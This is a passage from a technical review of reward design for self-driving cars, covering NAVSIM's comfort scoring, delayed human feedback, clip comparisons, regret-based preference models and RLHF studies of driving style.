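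One way to avoid setting exchange rates between aims is to rank them. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a method that puts correct lane changes first, followed by safety, traffic rules and finally comfort, so that no amount of smoothness can make up for a crash. Someone still has to choose a threshold for what counts as good enough on each aim. Without thresholds, comfort would matter only between plans that tied exactly on all three higher aims. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer *rulebooks*, which need no thresholds or weights. A rulebook lists rules in order of priority, and the planner looks for the action that breaks the fewest important ones.

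### How NAVSIM scores comfort

The driving benchmark NAVSIM protects safety by multiplying instead of adding. Its score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which researchers also use to build training rewards and preference pairs, as Shang and colleagues did. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the policy plans the next four seconds of a real recorded scene, and a simulator drives the plan at ten steps per second. The score for each scene is:

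$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car hits a road user and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- **EP (ego progress)** runs from 0 to 1 and compares the car's progress with an estimate of the most it could safely make.
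- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if a collision ever comes too close in time and 1 otherwise.
- **C (comfort)** is 1 if the car stays within every comfort limit and 0 otherwise.

A perfect plan scores 1. Failing only the comfort test lowers the score to 10/12, or 0.83, while a collision with another road user lowers it to 0. Comfort also counts for less than progress. An otherwise perfect plan that makes half the possible progress scores 9.5/12, or 0.79, which is lower than the score for failing only the comfort test.

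The main text of the NAVSIM paper says only that the comfort limits are "predetermined thresholds". The Autoware Foundation, which supports open-source software for self-driving cars, lists these figures for the comfort test in the benchmark's second version:

| Quantity | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk, forwards or backwards | 4.13 m/s³ |
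| Jerk, all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Turning rate | 0.95 radians per second |
| Change in turning rate | 1.93 radians per second squared |

The sideways limit is more than twice the level that people in de Winkel and colleagues' simulator called "terrible". Other researchers have chosen very different limits. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets its jerk limit at 0.9 m/s³, while *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (2024) uses 5 m/s³. A car could count as comfortable under the second limit with more than five times the jerk that the first allows.

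### Nearly every planner passes

These limits are so loose that the comfort test hardly distinguishes between planners. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares five planners on NAVSIM. Their total scores range from 83.9 to 94.0 out of 100, but four of them score 100 for comfort, and the fifth, which has the highest total, scores 99.8.

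That difference of 0.2 has almost no effect on the total. The benchmark scores each scene separately before averaging, so, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns, putting the average comfort and progress figures into the formula does not give the average total. But the effect of comfort still has an upper limit. Failing the comfort test takes at most 2/12 off a scene's score, or about 17 points out of 100, so failing it in 0.2% of scenes lowers the total by at most about 0.03 points, while the planners' totals are about 10 points apart.

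*NAVSIM* has an even clearer example, a baseline that ignores the cameras and keeps the same speed and direction. It leaves the drivable area in 42% of scenes and has a total score of only 20.6, but it scores 100 for comfort, compared with 99.9 for the human drivers.

The NAVSIM researchers conclude that policies learn smooth driving naturally by imitating people. That is plausible, and if so, comfort in the narrow sense of avoiding violent motion may be largely solved on this benchmark. But the constant-speed baseline got a perfect comfort score without imitating anyone, so the test is easy to pass. A planner could become much more pleasant to ride in without improving its comfort score.

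This also makes the comfort term a weak training signal. In GRPO, if every trajectory in a group avoids collisions, stays on the road and passes the comfort test, they all get the same extra 2/12, which cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

The benchmark's second version gives comfort more weight. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets out its formula, which adds penalties for ignoring traffic lights or driving in the wrong direction, a term for lane keeping, and an "extended comfort" test with the same weight as the original comfort test. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) explains that the new test compares two successive plans where they overlap in time. It can therefore catch a planner that switches from braking to accelerating between plans, even if each plan is smooth on its own. A plan that fails both comfort tests but is otherwise perfect scores 12/16, or 0.75.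 Some papers, including *ReactDrive* (2026), still use the original score.

### What a pass mark misses

A pass mark treats everything inside the limits as equally comfortable. Under the limits in the table, a car travelling at 15 m/s could make a smooth 3.5-metre lane change in 2.6 seconds and still pass. Its sideways acceleration would peak at 3.3 m/s², which is uncomfortable by any of the human ratings described earlier. A gentle six-second lane change would get the same mark. So would a lane change made for no reason, or one the car started, abandoned and started again, provided each movement was smooth enough.

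The timing of a yield is even harder to capture. The car that brakes late for a pedestrian in the earlier example would pass however frightened its passenger was, because 3.3 m/s² is within the limit. Knox and colleagues, who describe the same fright in passengers whose driver brakes later than they would like, considered how to write a term for passenger experience and did not find a satisfactory one. Ratings after each ride would be biased and might annoy people. Tracking whether passengers use the service again might be more reliable, but it would provide very little information about any particular yield.

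NAVSIM also cannot measure how the car affects other people. If the car pulls out in front of a cyclist, the simulated cyclist keeps following the recorded path and never brakes. The plan loses marks only if the two collide or come too close to colliding. The benchmark doesn't count the car as at fault when someone hits it from behind, and the NAVSIM researchers acknowledge that this gives little weight to what is behind the car. This is a serious gap when the car swerves out from behind a slow van into a faster lane.

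A four-second NAVSIM scene is too short to measure motion sickness. It would not contain one full cycle of the stop-and-go traffic described earlier, so the car would pass the comfort check every time even if its passengers were gradually becoming ill.

A developer could add a rule for each of these cases, but the right rule often depends on the situation. A braking limit, for instance, would have to be looser when a pedestrian appears unexpectedly. Abouelazm and colleagues found no paper that adjusted its reward to the driving context. They suggest switching between separate rewards for different manoeuvres, but acknowledge that someone would have to define every manoeuvre and decide when to switch.

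### When rules are enough

Once developers have chosen the limits for their comfort rules, they can have a computer check millions of trajectories without paying people to compare them. The results are also reproducible, so a policy that always makes the same plan for a scene gets the same NAVSIM score each time. Human judges are less consistent. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons.

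Anyone can also inspect a written rule. Knox and colleagues needed only three numbers and a few assumptions to find that the junction reward would favour a car that crashed every 120 metres. A neural network has no collision penalty to look up, so the same mistake could go unnoticed for longer. Some of their checks still work on a learned reward model. For example, a developer can compare its scores for a trip that ends in a crash and for a car that stays parked.

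Not every result depends on the exact weights. When the NAVSIM researchers gave progress, time to collision and comfort equal weight, the top three entries in their 2024 competition stayed in the same order. They also tested about 150 planners in a simulator where each one kept replanning for 15 seconds. PDMS predicted the simulator's results better than a score based on distance from the human driver's path did. This is evidence that PDMS predicts performance on longer drives, but the simulator scored the planners with similar rules, so the test doesn't show whether passengers would agree with PDMS.

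Rules are enough when the problem shows up in a measurable quantity and the limit is the same in almost every situation. For example, almost any jerk limit would reject the plan that alternates between 9 and 11 metres per second, because its jerk is about 16 m/s³, even though imitation learning could not distinguish that plan from a steady one. Rules also work well for checking that a software update hasn't made the braking rougher, because the developer only needs to compare two versions on the same measure.

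Developers can enforce a firm limit outside the reward. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, 2026) builds limits on acceleration and jerk into the set of actions that the policy can choose from, with separate limits for normal and aggressive driving. The reward then needs no weight for comfort, because the policy can't trade comfort for progress. Such a system would need an exception for emergencies, when the car must brake as hard as it can. For a low-speed shuttle on a fixed route, developers could plausibly list those exceptions in advance. In city traffic, they would have to decide how early the car should slow for every pedestrian who might step off the kerb, which limits on acceleration and jerk can't determine.

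## Why can people not judge a drive frame by frame?

A person using a language model can read two answers and say which is better, but a passenger has no comparable way to respond to each moment of a drive. In *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024) say that people cannot practically give preference feedback on driving frame by frame, and that this is why developers seldom use RLHF for cars. They say such feedback should capture events like a rapid lane change that frightens the passenger, aggressive braking, abrupt acceleration and a failure to yield to pedestrians. They propose inferring preferences from sensors on the car and on the person's body instead.

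The paper does not test this claim or explain what makes frame-by-frame feedback impractical. The obstacle could be the number of frames, the delay before a person reacts, how little one frame shows, or the difference between watching a drive and riding in it. Some of these are much easier to overcome than others. The conclusion about RLHF also doesn't follow, because Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips rather than judge single frames.

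### The number of frames

A 20-minute ride at ten frames a second has 12,000 frames. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that marking a single time step of a simple top-down racing game as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds on average. At that rate, labelling every frame of the ride would take about five and a half hours.

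Developers can avoid this problem fairly easily. People need to label only a sample of the frames, because the reward model scores the rest. A passenger could also hold down a button whenever she felt uncomfortable, which would take no longer than the ride.

A bigger concern is that each step label teaches the car little. Kazantzidis and colleagues also collected comparisons of two clips, which took about 7 seconds each, so an hour of work produced about 500 comparisons or about 2,200 step labels. With more than about 20 minutes of labelling, cars trained on comparisons scored considerably higher for covering the track than cars trained on step labels. Most of the labels came from one person, and each trained car drove only ten test episodes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the game should have favoured step labels, because anyone can see from one frame whether a car is on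 the grass, while comfort is much harder to see.

### A late button press

Suppose a passenger presses a button when she feels a jolt. If she presses it one second late, her label falls ten frames after the cause, when the car may be driving smoothly again. A reward model trained on that label would learn to penalise smooth driving.

TAMER, a 2009 method for training a policy on a person's live feedback, deals with the delay by spreading each response over the frames that came before it. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the method needs a probability density $f$ for the length of the delay. If a frame began $a$ seconds before the press and ended $b$ seconds before it, its share of the blame is

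$$c = \int_b^a f(x)\,dx$$

This is the probability that the press was about that frame. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) uses a gamma distribution for $f$, which assigns a low probability to feedback about much earlier events. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), it is unclear which distribution is best, and researchers often use a flat one limited by the average human reaction time.

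Suppose the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Each of the ten frames in that window then gets a tenth of the blame. If the jolt lasted two frames, those two get 20% of the blame, and eight harmless frames get the other 80%.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes two ways to train on these shares. One gives every frame its own label, so a press worth −1 becomes −0.1 on each of the ten frames. The other requires only that the weighted average of the model's ten predictions equal −1. Predicting −5 for the two frames with the jolt and 0 for the others would be correct, but predicting −1 for all ten would fit equally well. Deep TAMER, a later version that uses a neural network, also weights its training error by a delay curve. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) notes that Deep TAMER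 keeps a memory of past experience to cope with sparse and late feedback.

More presses help identify the jolt, because the harmless frames differ from one press to the next while the jolt recurs. They don't help rule out frames that nearly always come with the jolt, such as the late approach before a hard brake.

A reaction-time curve also covers only part of the delay, and no single curve fits the delays for jolts, slow yielding and carsickness. A passenger may respond to a jolt within a second, but if the car is slow to yield, she may wait a few seconds in the hope that it will brake. If she is getting carsick, she may not complain for many minutes.

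Even if her feedback were perfectly timed, the learning method would still have to interpret it. TAMER's policy picks the action it expects to get the best immediate feedback, without adding up later rewards. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that this works only if the trainer has already taken the future into account, and that TAMER learns a bad policy from feedback about the immediate step alone. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that COACH, a later method, instead treats feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the policy's usual behaviour.

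A passenger who reports how she feels from moment to moment gives feedback that TAMER handles badly. As the car approaches a crosswalk, coasting feels fine in every frame and braking feels slightly unpleasant. A policy that always chose the more comfortable next frame would put off braking until it was too late. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) warn that scoring single states can lead to a "reward-greed dilemma", and their platform for collecting human feedback, *Uni-RLHF*, has people rate whole clips instead.

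### What one frame shows

Of the two smooth lane changes from earlier, both at 15 m/s, the six-second one is gentle and the three-second one throws the passenger about. That difference is hard to see in a still picture taken halfway through. Both cars straddle the lane line, and the car making the three-second change points about 9 degrees away from the direction of the road, compared with about 4 degrees for the other. Adding an accelerometer reading to the picture wouldn't help, because both cars have zero sideways acceleration at that instant.

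"Abrupt" and "unnecessary" describe a whole manoeuvre, which lasts several seconds. Calculating speed takes at least two recorded positions, acceleration takes three and jerk takes four, so a single frame shows none of them. Even a frame with all three values attached would not show whether a lane change was necessary, or whether the car was about to abandon it and return to its original lane. Yang and colleagues make the general point that comfort and safety are long-horizon objectives, which labels for single points do not capture.

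A reward model can still score each frame, because its input can include the preceding few seconds. Getting these scores from a person is difficult, because they would have to rewatch those few seconds for every frame.

### Watching a drive without feeling it

Someone who rates recorded driving on a screen feels none of the motion. In the earlier braking example, doubling the jerk changed the car's recorded positions by less than 2 centimetres. A passenger might well feel that difference, but a viewer would see almost nothing, except perhaps a slight dip of the camera. A failure to yield is much easier to judge on video because it depends on the traffic around the car. Even then, a viewer who is in no danger may be less frightened than a passenger.

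The earlier experiments on comfort and perceived risk differed in their manoeuvres and questions as well as in what people could see and feel, so they can't show how much the medium matters. To measure its effect, researchers would need people to rate the same drives in a real car, in a moving simulator and on video.

### Comparing clips, and what it costs

The standard solution is to have people compare clips. They see a manoeuvre develop and answer after the clips have finished, so their reaction time doesn't matter. They also give far fewer answers than they would judging each frame. But if they watch on a screen, they still don't feel the motion.

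Clips have to be long enough to show the cause of a problem as well as its effect. In the earlier example of two cars approaching a pedestrian at 10 m/s, the late car keeps its speed for 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 3.3 m/s². A clip of the first 1.5 seconds shows a smooth ride, and a clip of the next 1.5 seconds shows hard braking for a pedestrian who is already close. Neither shows that the car should have slowed down sooner. A four-second clip shows the whole mistake, but it has 40 frames. A person who compares two such clips gives one answer about 80 unknown rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards.

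Suppose a person prefers the car that brakes early, and the reward model gives every frame of its clip 0. The late car's clip contains 15 frames of waiting to brake and 25 frames of hard braking. If those 40 frames total −3, the model predicts the person's choice with 95% confidence. Here are three of the many rewards that produce this total, with the totals they would give two other clips. In one, a child runs out 15 metres ahead, and the car immediately brakes hard for 30 frames. In the other, a pedestrian waits to cross for 15 frames while the car fails to slow, then he steps back and the car drives on. All other frames count as 0.

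| What the reward penalises | Each waiting frame | Each hard-braking frame | Late car | Child runs out | Pedestrian steps back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braking | 0 | −0.12 | −3 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Waiting | −0.2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both | −0.1 | −0.06 | −3 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

All three rewards fit the person's answer equally well, so the training loss does not favour any of them. But they would lead to very different driving. The reward that penalises only braking ranks the car that ignored a pedestrian above the car that braked for a child, while the reward that penalises only waiting reverses that order.

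A person could settle much of this by comparing the last two clips. The braking reward predicts with 97% confidence that she will prefer the car that ignored the pedestrian, and the waiting reward predicts with 95% confidence that she will prefer the car that braked for the child. If she prefers the car that braked, the braking reward becomes very hard to defend. However, late reactions and hard braking usually occur together, so pairs drawn at random from recorded driving would seldom distinguish the two rewards. Yang and colleagues also warn that preference training may achieve little if the paired trajectories don't involve a meaningful trade-off.

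A developer could avoid dividing the blame among frames by having the reward model give each planned trajectory a single score, which GRPO can use. But the network still has to learn which features of a trajectory people dislike, and it could learn to detect hard braking when people actually disliked the wait.

### Do people judge the total or the decision?

Christiano and colleagues' formula also assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a fast car heading for a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car in similar danger escapes with only a scrape. The second car has the lower total reward because only it has hit anything, but most people would presumably say it did better.

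Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the car's decisions fell short of the best available ones. When the outcome of each action is certain, the formula is:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the car could still collect from situation $s$. A clip in which the car always takes the best action has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The probability of preferring one clip to another depends on the difference between their regrets, just as it earlier depended on the difference between their total rewards.

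Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a stationary lorry, and can brake at no more than 7.5 m/s². It can stop in time only by braking as hard as possible for four seconds, starting now. Hard braking costs 1 point per second and a crash costs 100, so the best possible total is −4. A person compares two one-second clips:

- **The car carries on.** Its total during the clip is 0, but a crash is now unavoidable, so the best it can still get is −100. The regret is −4 − (0 − 100) = 96.
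- **The car brakes.** Its total during the clip is −1, and it needs three more seconds of braking, which will cost another 3. The regret is −4 − (−1 − 3) = 0.

The theory that people judge by totals predicts that 73% of them will prefer the car that is about to crash, while the theory that they judge by regret predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the car that brakes. This difference matters most for short clips. With longer clips the theories would agree, because after four seconds one car has crashed and the other has stopped. Knox and colleagues show that the two theories always agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

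If people judge by regret but a developer fits the reward model as if they compared total reward, the model has to score the braking frames above the coasting ones. Its scores then measure how much worse each action is than the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers use such scores as rewards. If the model learned them exactly, the mistake would be harmless, because the best action would always score 0 and any other action would score less. The policy with the highest total would therefore still always take the best action.

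In practice, though, comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine each frame's score exactly. Adding the same constant to every frame raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted preferences stay the same, but it can change which drive is best. If the constant is 0.01, a 20-minute trip gains 120 points and a 25-minute trip gains 150, which rewards the car for taking longer. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on totals can leave the best policy undetermined in this way, whereas preferences based on regret cannot. The constant doesn't change which trajectory is best when all trajectories have the same length, as in a benchmark of four-second plans.

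The two theories were also tested on 50 online workers, who learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. The workers then made 1,812 choices between short clips. The regret theory typically gave their actual choices a probability of about 57% (an average loss of 0.57), and the totals theory about 54% (0.62), compared with 50% (0.69) for guessing. Regret was better, but neither theory predicted individual choices well. The rewards learned under both theories led to near-perfect play when there was plenty of data, but with fewer comparisons, those learned under regret did so more often.

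Regret would be harder to use in traffic. Calculating it requires estimating the best possible drive from every situation, and updating those estimates whenever the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that was practical on a small grid. Their theory also assumes that people can recognise the best action, but a passenger who hasn't seen a fast car coming up behind may think a sensible wait was a mistake.

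A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. If the pedestrian steps back from the kerb, the car that failed to slow gives its passenger a smooth ride. Someone might be satisfied with that drive if they judged the outcome rather than the decision. For situations that involve chance, Knox and colleagues adjust the regret formula so that a bad decision still counts as bad when the outcome is lucky. They suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do.

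*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three wordings of the question in a similar delivery game. Three groups of nine people each answered a different one: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards the path with the higher total. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

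Training worked better. The researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate either totals or regret, and both groups' answers moved clearly towards the method they had learned. Only the training in totals carried over when people trained on one game and then judged another. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Even so, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted totals.

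Closer agreement with the theory didn't always produce a better reward. When people trained to judge by totals judged the game they had trained on, the rewards learned from their answers led to worse play than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of totals.

These were small experiments on a game whose rewards the participants already knew. Still, people may answer "Which ride would you rather have taken?" differently from "Which car drove better?", especially in the case of the pedestrian who stepped back. A developer should fit the answers with a formula that matches the question asked.

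### Asking people for more than a choice

People can also say what was wrong with a clip, or point to where it went wrong. Yuan and colleagues' platform supports both. It lets people compare two clips on each of several attributes, such as speed, safety and obedience to rules. A person could then say that the late car braked roughly and reacted too slowly, which a single overall choice can't express.

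The platform also lets people mark the important time steps in a clip. For the late car, a rater could mark the frame where the pedestrian came into view, and the rater's reaction time wouldn't matter because the clip is a recording. Yuan and colleagues use the marks to train a predictor of key moments and use its predictions to guide the policy. Their example is a maze in which the policy must pick up a key and unlock a door. Using the marks to divide blame between waiting and braking would need a different training method. TrajHF, the driving method in Li and colleagues' paper, also selects key frames.

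Kazantzidis and colleagues added reasons to the comparisons in their racing game. The labeller first said whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass, and chose a favourite only if both were. The training target was a 100% chance of preferring the first clip if only that clip was safe, and 75% if both were safe and the labeller preferred it. The model meets the 75% target when it gives the first clip a total reward 1.1 points higher, and a larger gap increases the loss. With a target of 100%, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can push the penalty for leaving the road well beyond the penalty for driving slowly.

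Giving reasons added less than a second to each comparison. After 500 comparisons, the car trained this way slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons. But it scored lower for covering the track than a car trained on comparisons that allowed ties. In a harder version of the game, the labeller chose from a list of reasons, and the most serious one set the target. A crash ranked above a pothole, and a pothole above grass.

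These reasons change how strongly a comparison counts, but they don't identify which frames were at fault. If a rater marked the late car's clip as unsafe, its total would fall further below the other clip's, but the model could still attribute the whole difference to the braking.

The method also depends on labellers recognising danger. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, the car still drove almost as well and rarely touched the grass. For pairs that included an unsafe clip, the car's driving broke down once more than about 15% of the answers were wrong. The game's top-down view makes grass easy to spot, but a person watching a real drive through the front camera could easily miss a car coming up fast from behind and mark a dangerous lane change as safe.

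## What have reward models trained on human comparisons of driving achieved?

Researchers first used simulators in which a few people chose between simple drawings of cars, and later used recordings of real traffic. The resulting models predict people's choices reasonably well, and policies trained on human judgements drive more like the judges wanted. But the judges always viewed the driving on a screen, and no study in this section measured how anyone felt while riding in a car.

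### Choosing an informative question

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, wanted to learn how a simulated car should drive from as few comparisons as possible. Their reward was a weighted sum, like the handwritten formulas described earlier. The researchers chose the features, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed, and people's answers set the weights. If $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the feature scores of a trajectory $\tau$, and $w$ lists the weights, the trajectory's reward is

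$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$$

The method gives every possible set of weights a probability, and updates these probabilities after each answer using Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto p(\text{answer} \mid w)\,p(w)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula can supply the middle term, the chance that someone with weights $w$ would give that answer.

Suppose there are only two features, clearance from other cars and speed, and three candidate sets of weights that start out equally likely. A person chooses car A, which drops back to leave more room, over car B, which keeps its speed. A scores 1 point higher than B on clearance and 1 point lower on speed.

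| Weights (clearance, speed) | A's reward minus B's | Chance of choosing A | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Balanced (2, 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hurried (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled so that the column adds up to one. The average weight on clearance rises from 2 to about 2.5, and the average weight on speed falls from 2 to about 1.5. If she gave the same answer to a similar question, the probability of the cautious weights would rise to 0.75. The real method does the same over a continuous range of weights.

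Before rescaling, the three products add up to 0.5, so her answer removed half of the total probability. Choosing B would also have removed half. If car A had instead been better than B by 1 point on both features, all three candidates would have given a 98% chance of choosing A. Choosing A would then have removed less than 2% and left the three candidates equally likely. Sadigh and colleagues' method, called *active learning*, looks for the question whose answer will remove the most probability. It also creates the two trajectories, within the limits of how the car can move, so it doesn't need a suitable pair from a recording.

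Sadigh and colleagues found that this method learned the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't create their own trajectories. Hard braking and late reactions usually occur together in recorded driving. An active method could create a pair of trajectories that separates them, but only if the researchers had included a feature for each.

Informative questions can also be bizarre. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows a pair of trajectories produced by a later method that maximises the information from each answer. In one, the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would reveal how much someone minds crashing compared with leaving the road, but hardly anything about which of two normal lane changes they would prefer.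 Katz and colleagues therefore picked two very different sets of reward weights that were both plausible given the previous answers, and showed the best trajectory for each.

### Learning a feature that nobody wrote

When Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on real people, it learned similar reward functions for the participants. The best trajectories under those rewards were safe and almost indistinguishable. People may agree about driving, or the features may have been too crude to express how they differ.

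Katz and colleagues recruited 15 people with driving licences. Each person saw a simulated three-lane road from above. One car moved from the right lane to the middle, and the person chose which of two trajectories a second car should follow. Each person answered 100 questions chosen by the method above, and then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone.

The basic reward had four handwritten features: staying near a lane centre, keeping up speed, pointing straight down the road and avoiding the other car. For each person, the researchers trained a small neural network to provide a fifth feature, using 70 of that person's answers for training and 30 to select the best networks. The extra feature improved predictions on the test questions for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose answers the handwritten features already predicted best.

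With only the handwritten features, nearly everyone's best trajectory was the same. One person, who had chosen many trajectories that went backwards, got a car that set off in reverse. Adding the learned feature made the best trajectories differ from person to person. All of them stayed on the road and avoided the other car, except the one for the person whose training had failed.

These rewards still could not represent an abrupt manoeuvre. They scored the car's position, heading and speed at each moment and added up the results, so the order of the moments made no difference. A car that alternated between 9 and 11 metres per second at every step would score the same for speed as one that spent the first half of the clip at 9 and the second half at 11. The reward therefore could not have learned a participant's dislike of the first car's jerking.

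The learned feature was also limited by its inputs. One participant's feature was highest when the car was just to the left of the other vehicle, which Katz and colleagues interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. But the network received only the distance between the cars, so it couldn't distinguish being ahead from being behind. After the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, the feature was higher when the car was ahead.

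Katz and colleagues judged the final trajectories themselves rather than asking the participants which they liked. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) did ask participants, in a laboratory study of driving style. Some rewards were learned from comparisons alone, while others also used people's answers to questions about the features. The participants preferred the driving produced by the rewards that also used these answers. Their preference is better evidence that a learned reward matches people's wishes than its accuracy on held-out comparisons, although they were still not riding in a car.

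### Cautious and aggressive lane changes

Neither Sadigh and colleagues nor Katz and colleagues used RL to train a policy that could respond to new traffic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) carried out all three steps of RLHF in the traffic simulator SUMO. The car first learned from a handwritten reward that favored keeping up speed and subtracted 10 for a collision and 1 for each lane change.

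The researchers then collected 6,000 sets of clips of this car changing lanes and showed them in pairs to people who preferred either a conservative or an aggressive style. Each clip lasted five seconds in a scenario with a parked vehicle and eight seconds in one with moving traffic. Viewers could skip a pair if they had no preference, and they tended to skip clips with abnormal lane changes or possible collisions. Wang and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

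They trained one reward model for conservative driving and another for aggressive driving, then used PPO to produce a policy for each style. They let PPO change only the last two layers of the network to preserve the car's basic skills.

The main measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead just before a lane change. In the labelled clips, the aggressive viewers preferred lane changes made less than 40 metres behind that vehicle in more than 85% of cases, and the conservative viewers preferred larger gaps in more than 90%. The researchers therefore used 40 metres to separate the two styles. They ran each policy 1,000 times.

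| Scenario | Aggressive policy, lane changes within 40 m | Conservative policy, lane changes beyond 40 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parked vehicle | up 49.1% | up 6.7% |
| Moving traffic | up 27.4% | up 35.5% |

Both policies moved in the right direction from the original, so the reward models had captured at least this difference in style. But a single line of code that set when the car changed lanes could have produced much the same result. A stronger test would have checked whether the models also captured preferences that the researchers couldn't summarise in one number.

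The risk at 40 metres also depends on how fast the car is closing the gap. At the 70 km/h limit in the first scenario, a car 40 metres behind a parked vehicle is about two seconds from hitting it. In the second scenario, the other vehicles travel at up to 72 km/h. A car 40 metres behind one moving at that speed would hit it in three seconds at 120 km/h, but in 18 seconds at 80 km/h. All three cases count as aggressive, although probably only the first two would alarm a passenger.

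The study also reveals little about the swerve itself, because the policy could only change lanes left or right, keep going, or speed up or slow down at 2 m/s². It could learn when people wanted a lane change, but it had no control over how sharply the car steered.

### From simulated roads to recorded traffic

Recorded scenes contain real roads and drivers, but people can compare only the driving that someone has planned or predicted for those scenes. In *HPTP*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) worked on predicting where a vehicle will go next. They used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and selected about 1,500 scenes in which at least one of two prediction models had done badly.

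For each scene, a labeller saw ten possible paths from each model and chose the set that was more varied while still obeying the rules of the road. Each choice took 20 seconds on average, so making all the choices would take about eight hours.

Rahimi and Alahi then trained three reward models on these choices. One learned only from the scene and the paths, and it predicted people's choices with 69% accuracy. Another used 44 hand-designed features, such as how far a path strayed from the road, and reached 78.5%. The third combined the two approaches and reached 80%.

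With so few comparisons, most of the accuracy came from hand-written features. A developer building a comfort reward from a similar number of comparisons would probably do well to calculate acceleration, jerk and gaps first, then use the comparisons to weight them.

Training one of the prediction models on the combined reward helped a little in the hardest scenes, where the endpoint error of the closest of its ten predicted paths fell from 9.28 to 8.63 metres. The average error over all scenes stayed at 1.68 metres. Better predictions might help a car yield earlier, but this study didn't test planning or comfort.

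A trained reward model can also improve a system that generates driving. *Gen-Drive* (2024) draws several samples from its generator and trains it to produce more like those that the reward model scores above the group's average, as in GRPO.

Some studies of "preferences" fall outside this section because they generate the preferences automatically, as Shang and colleagues did. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a formula to sort trajectories into "desirable" and "undesirable" ones.

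### Waymo's rater scores

The robotaxi company Waymo has published human ratings of alternative plans for real scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 recorded segments, each 20 seconds long, that focus on unusual events such as a cyclist losing control or debris in the road. Such events make up less than 0.03% of the driving in Waymo's logs.

The raters first find the earliest moment at which the event is visible in the cameras. A model then generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters pick three, including at least one they consider appropriate. They can move back and forth through the camera images and a map, and see how each trajectory would interact with the other road users' actual movements.

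Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

| Fault | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe driving, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting too late | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Inefficient driving, such as needless lane changes or hesitation | 1 |
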